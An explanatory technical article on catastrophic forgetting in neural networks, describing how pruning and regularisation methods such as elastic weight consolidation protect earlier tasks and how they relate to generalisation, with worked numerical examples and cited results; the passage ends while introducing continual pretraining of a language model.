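# Pruning and regularisation against forgetting in neural networks, and their effect on generalisation

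## What forgetting, pruning, regularisation and generalisation mean

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of earlier abilities in an artificial neural network after training on something new. A network that reads handwritten digits well and then trains only on letters will often misread the digits afterwards. To avoid this, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). This takes a lot of computation, which two families of techniques could reduce. Pruning sets some of the network's weights to zero, which can free them for a new task or undo part of what new training changed. Regularisation restricts how training may change the network. Researchers also credit both with improving generalisation, the network's performance on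 examples that were not in its training data, but this claim needs separate evidence.

### Weights and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. A small digit classifier has thousands of weights, a large language model billions. Training sets their values. The network processes some examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs lie from the correct answers, and the gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Each weight then takes a small step against its gradient:

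new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times, to reduce the training loss, which *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) defines as the average loss over the training examples. Forgetting starts when that average leaves out earlier examples. Suppose training on task A has ended and training on task B begins with only B's examples. The average no longer includes A's examples, so if raising a weight by 0.3 lowers the loss on B, the gradient step raises it, however much the answers on A depended on the old value.

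McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that simple networks lost earlier material drastically after even a little training on new data. This was worse than early researchers had expected. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues had speculated that the many small changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if examples of A and B alternate during training, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Some setting of the weights works for both tasks, but training on B alone does not favour it over settings that work only for B.

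### Measuring forgetting

Take a network that learns task A and then task B, with accuracy measured on test images that it never trained on (the numbers are invented):

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 95% | 10% |
| After further training on B | 60% | 94% |

Forgetting is the fall in the first column, 35 percentage points. If the network had scored only 70% on A before training on B, the same final 60% would mean 10 points of forgetting. For longer sequences of tasks, *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averages the drop in score on each earlier task, measured from just after the network learned that task to after it learned the last one. Training on B can also improve the score on A. This is called positive backward transfer, and it has proved hard to achieve.

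Average accuracy over tasks doesn't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. A network that has forgotten A and learned B, with 0% on A and 100% on B, has the same average as one that has kept A and learned nothing of B. Freezing every weight prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning B. Evaluating a method against forgetting therefore requires two measurements, how much of A the network retains and how much of B it learns. Improving one often worsens the other, a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

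### Old tasks, unseen examples and other distributions

Hoefler and colleagues define generalisation as performance on unseen data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For a digit classifier, that means new images from the same collection of handwriting. A network that scores far better on its training images than on these new ones has overfitted, meaning it has learned patterns that appear in the training set only by chance. Photographs of house numbers also show digits but come from a different distribution, so a network can do very well on unseen handwriting and badly on them.

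Forgetting is easy to confuse with both. In the table above, the 95% and the 60% both measure generalisation on A, since they come from unseen images. Forgetting is the drop from the earlier figure to the later one. A network that never trains on B forgets nothing, but it may still overfit A or fail on house numbers. So evidence that a technique improves generalisation doesn't show that it protects old tasks, or vice versa. Confusingly, Wang and colleagues also count useful losses as forgetting, such as shedding noise memorised from the training set or erasing a person's private data on request.

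Pruning causes a different kind of loss from forgetting. If half the weights are removed from the network that scores 95% on A, its score might fall to 88%. The missing 7 points are a pruning loss because the network has not been trained on anything new, and further training on A's data may well recover them. In practice, the two losses often occur together. When engineers prune a model and then retrain it on data narrower than the original, an ability may be missing because its weights were removed or because retraining overwrote it. To distinguish these causes, engineers need to test the ability between pruning and retraining, and preferably compare the pruned model with a dense model retrained on the same data.

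### Three versions of the same digits

How badly a network forgets depends heavily on what it has to predict afterwards. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios and illustrates them with Split MNIST, a toy problem that divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias trained a small network on the five tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting, and compared it with the same network trained on all the tasks together.

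| Scenario | Question at test time | Accuracy, one task after another | Accuracy, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image comes from a known pair, say 0 and 1. Which of the two is it? | 87% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown. Is the digit the first or the second of its pair (in effect, even or odd)? | 59% | 98% |
| Class-incremental | The pair is unknown. Which of the ten digits is it? | 20% | 98% |

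In task-incremental learning, the network is always given the identity of the task, so each task can have its own output units or even its own network, in which case nothing is forgotten. In domain-incremental learning, the kind of problem stays the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in sunshine has to handle rain. In class-incremental learning, new categories are added over time, and the network must choose among all of them, including between categories that never appeared together in training.

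Guessing would score 50% in the first two rows and 10% in the third, so the 87% is a serious loss and the 59% is not far above chance. The 20% is what a network scores if it recognises the last two digits and labels every other image as one of them. The images, task order and hidden layers were the same in every row, so a claim that a method prevents forgetting means little unless we know which row it refers to.

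### Pruning and what it saves

*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) defines pruning as an optimisation problem. Each weight is multiplied by a mask entry, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it is removed, and the goal is to find the weights and mask that give the lowest loss with at most k ones in the mask. Nobody solves this exactly, because even with 100 weights there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which half to keep. Practical methods give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, uses the weight's absolute value as its score. The network is usually then retrained with the removed weights held at zero.

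Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, filters in an image network, attention heads in a language model, or sometimes entire layers. The choice affects how much memory and computation pruning saves. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights in a square table. Removing 500 neurons leaves an ordinary table half the size, which takes half the memory and about half the arithmetic on any machine. The next layer also shrinks because it loses half its inputs. However, structured pruning is coarse, since removing a neuron also removes its useful weights.

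Unstructured pruning can remove weights individually, but the positions of the remaining weights must then be stored along with their values. A million 16-bit weights take up 2 MB. At 90% sparsity, the 100,000 remaining values take up 0.2 MB. The simplest way to record their positions is a bitmap, with one bit for each of the million original positions, which adds 0.125 MB. The total is 0.325 MB, about 6 times smaller than the original, although the sparsity alone would suggest 10 times. Listing the position of each remaining weight instead takes 20 bits per weight, or 0.25 MB, which is twice the size of the bitmap. The list is smaller than the bitmap only above 95% sparsity. At 99%, the total is 0.045 MB with a list and 0.145 MB with a bitmap.

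At 50% sparsity, the same calculation gives 1.125 MB, or 56% of the original 2 MB. *Celty* (2026), which describes a storage format for pruned language models, gives 56% as the theoretical bound for a bitmap and about 64% for a bitmap in practice.

Pruning saves memory more easily than it saves time. A graphics processor multiplies dense tables in large regular blocks, and a zero inside a block takes as long to process as any other number. To skip scattered zeros, a program must read and decode the positions of the remaining numbers and gather the matching inputs, which can take longer than the multiplications it avoids. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, report that at around 50% sparsity, roughly the most that language models tolerate, every earlier program for sparse multiplication ran slower than the standard dense one on modern hardware.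 Their program was the first to run faster, which it does when the model generates text for a few dozen users at once. It is still slower than dense multiplication when the model reads long prompts.

Chip makers offer a compromise, semi-structured pruning, which allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. NVIDIA's processors can skip the zeros in this 2:4 pattern, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a speed-up of up to two times. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) measured a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times on a language model's main layers when the weights were already at the lowest precision the hardware supports. Memory shrinks by less than half here too, because the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. With 8-bit weights, the pattern takes 5 bits per original weight, four for the values and one for the positions. Two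 widely used open-source packages dropped support for the 2:4 pattern in 2026 because few people relied on it.

The regular pattern also makes the model's predictions worse. Lu and colleagues report the perplexity of a Llama model with 7 billion weights; lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The dense model had a perplexity of 5.47. Removing half the weights with a method called Wanda raised this to 7.79 when the zeros could fall anywhere, and to 11.6 under the 2:4 rule.

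### Penalties towards zero and penalties towards the old values

Regularisation covers any addition to training that restricts the solutions it reaches. Very often the addition is a penalty, and training then minimises

loss on the new task + λ × penalty

where λ, the penalty strength, sets how heavily the penalty counts. What the penalty measures makes all the difference to old knowledge. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, set two versions side by side. Weight decay, the standard one, penalises the size of the weights. Their alternative penalises distance from the values the network had before the new training:

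weight decay: ½ × the sum of (weight)²

pull towards old values: ½ × the sum of (weight − old weight)²

If a weight ended training on task A at 2 and has no effect on the new task, the gradient of the new loss for that weight is zero. Weight decay adds a gradient of 2λ, so each step shrinks the weight a little towards zero, even if task A needed it. A penalty that pulls towards the old value adds a gradient of λ × (2 − 2) = 0, so the weight does not change. Li and colleagues therefore argue that weight decay is the wrong default for fine-tuning, because it moves weights away from the pretrained values that the network was supposed to build on. In their image classification experiments, every penalty they tried that pulled towards the old values did better than weight decay. They measured accuracy on the new task, so this is evidence about generalisation on that task and only indirectly about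 forgetting.

Penalising absolute values instead of squares drives many of the penalised quantities to exactly zero. Such a penalty prunes the network during training if it is applied to the weights, and leaves many weights unchanged if it is applied to changes in the weights. Other forms of regularisation leave the weights free to change and penalise changes in the network's outputs on chosen inputs.

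### The cost of changing a weight

Pulling every weight back equally hard is crude, since some weights matter to task A and others hardly do, and removing the smallest weights is similarly crude. A more careful version of either technique needs an estimate of how much task A's loss rises when a given weight changes, which can be derived with a little calculus.

Suppose a weight of the trained network changes by an amount d. The Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point, gives

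rise in A's loss ≈ g·d + ½·h·d²

Here g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. If training on A has reached a minimum, g is zero and the first term drops out, leaving ½·h·d². A large h means the weight is in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small move raises the loss sharply, but when h is near zero the valley floor is flat and the weight can move a long way before performance on A suffers.

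In continual learning, training on B determines d, and the sum of ½·h·d² over all weights estimates the harm to A. Elastic weight consolidation uses a sum of this form as its penalty, with Fisher information standing in for the curvature. In pruning, d is fixed in advance. Setting a weight w to zero means d = −w, so the cost is ½·h·w². Two weights are enough to show how much the curvature matters:

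| Weight | Curvature | Cost of removing it | Cost of shifting it by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0045 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 because it is smaller, which raises the loss by 1.25. A score that includes the curvature removes the weight of 2 instead, which raises the loss by only 0.2. The last column applies the same calculation to forgetting. If a new task shifts both weights by 0.3, the shift in the weight of 0.5 raises the old task's loss a hundred times as much as the shift in the weight of 2, but a penalty based only on distance from the old values would treat both shifts equally.

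In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla based a pruning method on ½·h·w², which they called the saliency of a weight. The method is to train a network, compute the curvature h for every weight, delete the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain, and repeat. Computing the curvatures takes about as much computation as computing a gradient. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is nearly quadratic around it, and that deleting several weights together increases the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each alone.

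The test network had 2,578 adjustable weights and read handwritten postcode digits. Deleting weights by saliency raised the error significantly less than deleting them by magnitude, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted rise in error matched the real one until about 800 weights, some 30%, had been deleted. After that, the weights' effects on one another and the larger size of those being deleted made the estimate inaccurate. With retraining, the network lost almost no performance on training or test images until about 60% of the weights had been deleted. A penalty based on curvature similarly describes A's loss near the old weights and becomes less reliable as training on B moves the network away from them.

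In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork rejected the assumption that the error increase from deleting several weights is the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Weights often have overlapping effects, so adjusting one can compensate for deleting another. For example, two weights of 1 might each have curvature 1, with a cross term of 0.9 that measures how far their effects overlap. Deleting the first and leaving the second alone raises the error by 0.5. Deleting the first and raising the second to 1.9 raises the error by only 0.095. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), including the cross terms. At each step it finds the weight whose deletion raises the error least once all the others have adjusted, then deletes it and makes those adjustments directly, without retraining. Optimal Brain Damage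 is the special case in which all cross terms are zero, and magnitude pruning is the case in which every weight also has the same curvature.

Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they examined. One trained network had nine weights and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight from it whose loss retraining could not repair, while Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. On three small benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay while using 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. These networks are tiny, and the method does not scale easily. The Hessian for a million weights has a trillion entries, so methods for larger networks commonly go back to one importance score per weight,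 or to plain magnitude, and accept some wrong deletions.

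## Elastic weight consolidation and the protection of important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains a network on a new task with a penalty that pulls each weight back towards its old value, most strongly for the weights that matter most to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compared the penalty to springs of unequal stiffness, hence the word "elastic". "Consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if those connections are erased.

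EWC relies on the fact that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well. At least one of the settings that solve task B is probably close to the solution for task A, and the penalty steers training towards it. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that a large share of continual-learning studies still used EWC as a baseline nearly a decade after it was introduced.

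### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, D_A and D_B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect which weights are best. The middle term, the posterior, contains everything that task A's data contribute, and gives the probability of each setting of the weights after training on A. With the exact posterior, training on B alone would have the same optimum as training on both tasks together.

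Nobody can compute this posterior for a real network, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ*_A, the weights at the end of training on A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola, and each weight contributes −½·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_A,i)², where a larger F_i means a narrower curve. Reversing the signs turns log-probabilities into losses, and training on B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

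where the sum runs over all the weights. For losses summed over examples, the derivation itself fixes λ at 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues left it adjustable and chose its value by trial.

F_i is the weight's Fisher information, an average of squared gradients. Each gradient measures how fast the log-probability of a possible label for an image from task A changes as the weight changes. The squared gradients are averaged over the labels in proportion to the network's own probabilities, and then over the images. Near a minimum of the loss, F_i equals the curvature, but it requires only first derivatives and can never be negative.

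A classifier with one weight, two labels and an input of 1 makes this concrete. If the network gives the correct label a probability of p, the gradient is 1 − p for that label and −p for the other, so

F = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network's prediction is at chance (p = 0.5) and 0.0099 when it is nearly certain (p = 0.99). A network trained to high confidence on an easy task therefore has very small F values, and λ has to be large to compensate. van de Ven and Tolias found this with pairs of digits, where EWC worked well only with λ several orders of magnitude above the usual range. They suspect that some earlier reports of failure on this task came from testing too narrow a range of λ.

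The method also uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which ignores the cross terms between weights, as Optimal Brain Damage did in pruning. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, yet both changes add to the penalty. Raising both by 1 increases the loss on task A by twice the penalty.

### Two weights under three penalties

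The two weights from the curvature example start at 0.5 and 2, with F values of 10 and 0.1. Suppose that task B's loss is lowest when each has risen by 1, and that its curvature is 1 for both. A rise of d then leaves a loss of ½(1 − d)² on B and adds a penalty of ½·λ·F·d². The total is lowest at

d = 1 / (1 + λF)

| Penalty | Rise of the weight at 0.5 | Rise of the weight at 2 | Added loss on A | Remaining loss on B |
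|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform, strength 5.05 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.697 |
| Elastic, λ = 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The uniform penalty uses the average of the two F values for both weights. It does worse than the elastic penalty on both tasks because it constrains the weight that A hardly needs too strongly and the one that A depends on too weakly. A weaker uniform penalty could match the elastic penalty's loss of 0.417 on B, but its loss on A would then be 0.63, more than seven times the elastic penalty's. Raising λ to 10 in the elastic penalty cuts the loss on A to 0.013 but raises the loss on B to 0.615. The stability–plasticity trade-off therefore remains, but the elastic penalty gives a lower loss on one task for the same loss on the other.

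### Permuted digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built their first test from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each task applies its own fixed random shuffle to the pixels of every image, and the network has to classify the digit. The tasks are equally hard, but each needs a different solution. The test is domain-incremental because the ten labels stay the same and the network gets no input identifying the shuffle.

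A network with two hidden layers of 400 units was trained on three shuffles in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first shuffle fell steadily once training on the second began. A uniform penalty on moving the weights from their old values preserved much more of the accuracy on the first shuffle, but the network could not learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new shuffles and remained accurate on the old ones.

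A longer test compared EWC with dropout, a regularisation technique that switches off random units at each training step. Earlier researchers had used dropout to reduce forgetting, with reasonable results on at most two shuffles. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for dropout, but it still failed to scale to more tasks, while EWC's error grew only modestly as tasks were added.

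The original paper shows these results as curves. Van de Ven and Tolias ran a similar test with ten shuffles and a larger network. Average accuracy over all ten was 78.5% with plain training, 94.3% with EWC and 97.6% with training on all the data together, so EWC closed about five-sixths of the gap between plain and joint training.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also measured how far the Fisher values of two tasks overlap, to test whether EWC gives each task its own part of the network. When the pixel shuffles differed only in a small square at the centre of the image, the two tasks relied on similar weights in every layer. When the shuffles differed across nearly the whole image, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where both had to produce the same ten labels.

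A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting but slightly impairs learning of later tasks. They could not match the original's accuracy, possibly because they used different settings or a smaller search. Over ten shuffles, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task, because plain training also caused little forgetting. The difference was larger when the tasks were rotations of the digits, from 0° to 90°.

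The replication also exposed a problem with a stopping rule from the original dropout comparison. The rule ended training on a task once the error on all the shuffles seen so far had risen for more than five steps in a row. In the replication, forgetting of earlier tasks raised this error long before the network overfitted, so most tasks got only about two effective passes through the data. By cutting new learning short, the rule itself limits forgetting, which makes it harder to credit the penalty with the result. Loke and colleagues therefore also trained for a fixed ten passes.

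They also found that very large values of λ sometimes made training diverge. This happens because each step of gradient descent, apart from the effect of the new task, multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by 1 − learning rate × λ × F. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ at 10,000, any weight with F above 0.2 overshoots its old value by more at every step. The weights with the largest F values therefore limit how large λ can be, although the network may need a larger λ to protect its many weights with small F values.

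### Ten Atari games

In the second test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single network to play ten Atari games by trial and error. They drew the games from 19 that a network of this type could learn to play at human level when trained on only that game. The network trained on the games in random order and returned to each several times. The score for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The results are averages over ten sets of games, with four runs of each set.

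With plain training, the network never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total score stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several games and remained able to play them, though it scored lower in total than ten separate networks.

The penalty was only one part of this system. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and each game had a few parameters of its own in every layer. A separate module identified the game from the screen, and the system stored recent experience for each game it recognised. Supplying the true identity of the game improved the total score only modestly. The penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play, and the scores with and without EWC diverged once protected games started to come up again, which is good evidence that the penalty contributed.

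### How well the Fisher information measures importance

To find out why EWC fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the measure identifies sensitive weights. They then confined the noise to changes that should not affect the output according to the Fisher information, but this did as much damage as the concentrated noise. They concluded that the method overstates the certainty that some weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

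One source of error is that F describes the loss only near the old weights. Another is that programmers compute F in different ways. The original paper does not specify how to calculate it, and van de Ven found several versions in public code. He compared five of them on ten categories of small photographs, split into five tasks of two categories each, with the task known at test time. He averaged the results over 30 runs.

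| Calculation of F | Gradients that it squares | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 69.5% | 627 s |
| Exact | Every label, for every image | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, on a sample | Every label, for 500 images | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled label | One label per image, drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The correct label only | 83.3% | 817 s |
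| Batched | The combined gradient of 128 images | 83.4% | 667 s |

The one-weight classifier illustrates the errors in the versions that need less computation. At p = 0.99, the exact value is 0.0099, but the empirical version squares only the gradient for the correct label and gives (1 − p)² = 0.0001, about a hundredth as much. The batched version adds up the gradients before squaring them, so a gradient of 0.3 from one image cancels one of −0.3 from another, although the weight matters to both. The batched version is probably the most common, because two popular software libraries use it.

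Every version beat training without a penalty by about 14 points or more, but the versions differed much less from each other. The exact calculation beat the empirical version by only about 1.6 points, with a standard error of around 0.7 on each figure, though van de Ven describes its advantage as significant. His finding that the versions need very different values of λ is better supported. On pairs of digits, all five versions reached about 99%, but the batched one needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A researcher who copies λ from another paper may therefore get a penalty that is far too weak or too strong, and report that EWC does not work. When computation is scarce, van de Ven recommends the exact calculation on fewer images.

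An estimate that takes even less computation is already available after most training runs. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient to set its step sizes. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) replaced the Fisher information with this average. EWC's accuracy was 99.6% with the Fisher information and 98.6% with the substitute on pairs of digits, 94.6% and 94.5% on permuted digits, and 76.0% and 75.3% on photographs in 100 categories. The text of the paper describes the substitute as slightly better for EWC, but its accuracy is slightly lower in all three of these results. Calculating the Fisher information took about 1,250 seconds, while loading the optimiser's average took less than one.

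Adam averages the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so its values are on a different scale from the Fisher information. Accuracy on the 100 categories fell to 61.5% when λ was left at the value tuned for the Fisher information. Multiplying λ by the number of training examples used for the original calculation gave a good starting point for tuning.

### Other measures of importance

Synaptic Intelligence, a method from 2017, uses the same quadratic penalty as EWC but measures importance during training on the old task. At each step it multiplies a weight's movement by the downhill slope of the loss, which gives that weight's share of the fall in loss. It adds up these shares and divides by the square of the weight's total movement, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. If the loss is a parabola with curvature h and the weight moves a distance d to its minimum, the loss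 falls by ½·h·d². Dividing by d² leaves ½·h, which is nearly the quantity that EWC uses.

Memory Aware Synapses (2018) measures a weight's importance by how much the size of the network's outputs changes when that weight changes, so it does not need labels. *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (Kutalev, 2022) compared it with Fisher information and Synaptic Intelligence on a small network trained on ten permuted-digit tasks. The pairwise correlations between the three measures were all above 0.75.

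A fourth measure, the total signal that has passed through a weight, correlated with the others at about 0.6 in the first layer and negatively in the last. Yet Kutalev reports that it protects old tasks about as well as the others do. Either many different choices of weights to protect are good enough, or permuted digits are too easy a test to separate good measures from poor ones. Success on that test is therefore weak evidence that a measure identifies the weights that matter.

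### Penalties from more than two tasks

A network that has learned tasks A and B must retain both while it trains on task C. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding a second penalty centred on the weights at the end of training on B. Ferenc Huszár objected in a 2018 note, which van de Ven and Tolias summarise, that the Bayesian derivation instead leads to a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

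An example with one weight shows the difference between using two separate penalties and using a single one. Suppose task A's loss is ½w² and task B's is ½(w − 1)². Training on A ends at w = 0. Training on B with A's penalty then ends at 0.5, which minimises the sum of the two losses and gives each task a loss of 0.125. Two separate penalties, one centred on 0 and the other on 0.5, have their combined minimum at 0.25. They count A twice, because the value 0.5 already takes A into account. If task C has no use for this weight, training on C moves it from 0.5 to 0.25, and the loss on B more than doubles to 0.281. A single penalty centred on 0.5, with the two F values added, equals the sum of the two losses apart from a constant.

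Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied, also in 2018, with *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*, which defends the original penalty by its results. Later measurements suggest that the choice between the two forms often matters little. Van de Ven and Tolias compared the original with "online EWC", which uses the single penalty. On pairs of digits with the task known, accuracy was 98.6% for the original and 99.1% for the online version. On permuted digits with the task unknown, it was 94.3% and 94.4%. The online version did clearly better only when the network had to identify both the digit and the permutation, and both results were poor (33.9% against 25.0%). Huszár's form follows from the derivation and did at least about as well in these tests, so there is little reason to prefer the original.

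### Telling apart classes from different tasks

The results so far come from tests in which the network either is given the task's identity or does not need to infer it. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested EWC and other methods on the five pairs of digits in all three scenarios, including the class-incremental one.

| Method | Task known | Task unknown, first or second of its pair | Task unknown, all ten digits |
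|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

EWC nearly eliminates the loss in the first column and has no measurable effect in the last. Van de Ven and Tolias searched a wide range of λ values, so the result in the last column is not evidence that λ was too small. Replay uses a second network to generate images resembling the old digits and mixes them into the new training data.

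Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, explain the failure with an argument that applies to any method that protects weights without keeping old data. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. To label an old image correctly after training on new classes, it must score the image's own class above the new ones. The new classes do not yet have scores during the first task, and the old images are no longer available during the second. Training therefore never compares the scores of old and new classes on an old image, and cannot correct them if a new class scores higher.

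Their smallest example has four data points of two numbers each, and one pair of weights per class. A class's score is the dot product of its weights and the input. The first task trains the weights for classes 0 and 1, which then stay frozen. The second task trains the weights for classes 2 and 3.

| Data point | True class | Score for 0, weights (−1, 0) | Score for 1, weights (1, 0) | Score for 2, weights (1, 2) | Score for 3, weights (−1, 3) |
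|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Every answer is right when only the classes within a task are compared, but wrong when all four classes are compared. For example, the first point scores higher for class 0 than for class 1, and the last scores higher for class 3 than for class 2. Training on the second task could correct the last two rows, because it includes those points and could compare all four scores. It cannot correct the first two rows, and protecting the old weights perfectly does not help, because those weights never changed.

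The missing comparison also affects the features a network learns. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to separate white cats from black cats, and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both tasks, so training doesn't teach the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

Lesort and colleagues then trained a network in turn on ten classes each of digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. When the network knew which set an image came from, EWC and two related methods did much better than plain training. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, they did hardly any better. Storing 100 images per class and mixing them into later training worked in both cases. Lesort and colleagues had tuned λ for the easier case and reused it in the harder one, which may have disadvantaged EWC somewhat, but the wide search by van de Ven and Tolias supports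 the same conclusion.

The argument shows only that weight protection cannot guarantee correct comparisons between tasks; the comparisons may still be correct by chance. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning when tasks use different actions. The Atari system largely avoided the problem because all the games shared one set of 18 actions and a separate module identified the game.

### Less room for each new task

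Every task adds to the Fisher values, so each weight becomes harder to change over time. In the two-weight example, the weight at 2 has an F of 0.1 and rises by 0.909 when the next task alone would raise it by 1. If every further task also adds 0.1, the weight would rise by only 0.5 after ten tasks and 0.1 after ninety, even though it mattered little to any single task.

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, derive this decline for a simple network, building on an analysis by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The network has M hidden units, and each task is to associate one random pattern with a random yes-or-no answer. Each task adds 1/M to the F value of every output weight, so after t tasks the total is t/M. The next task then minimises

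½ × (output − answer)² + ½ × (t/M) × (change in the weights)²

For a pattern of length 1, the best solution removes only part of the error that the network starts with:

share of the error removed = 1 / (t/M + 1)

With M = 100 hidden units, the network removes 91% of the error after ten tasks, half after 100 and a tenth after 900. Once the number of tasks t is much larger than M, the share of error removed falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/t. The network needs capacity for about M patterns from the start, although in practice nobody knows how many tasks will come.

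Random patterns are the worst case because they have nothing in common. When tasks share structure, weights protected for one task also serve the next. Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments with EWC in fixed-size networks are consistent with this. On ten permuted-digit tasks, accuracy rose from 44% with 12,700 weights to 60% with twice as many and 76% with four times as many. On five pairs of photograph categories, where a frozen pretrained network supplied the features, increasing the trainable part from 82,000 to 1.5 million weights left accuracy at about 85%.

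One remedy is to let old Fisher values fade. Raghunathan and colleagues keep a running average that multiplies the earlier values by 0.9 with each new task. This stops the total from growing without limit, so the network can still learn, but it forgets more because a task has only 35% of its original protection after ten more tasks.

The proposed remedy, NORACL, adds neurons when a layer's existing ones are both fully used and important to earlier tasks. The new weights start with an F of zero, so they can change freely. On the ten permuted-digit tasks, NORACL reached 80% accuracy with 47,600 weights, while the largest fixed network reached 76% with 50,800. On 50 such tasks, it also finished ahead of two fixed networks, but its average accuracy was only about 48%, so growth slowed the decline in these small networks but did not stop it.

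### Use in language models

Elastic weight consolidation is also difficult to apply to language models because computing F requires data from the old task, and developers rarely release the text they used for pretraining. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) instead computed the empirical version of F on MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, to estimate which weights the model's existing knowledge depended on. They trained all 2 billion weights of Google's Gemma2 model on Lithuanian web text, a tenth of the Lithuanian part of a large public collection. They trained it without a penalty and with five values of λ from 100 to 10¹², then tested each resulting model on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

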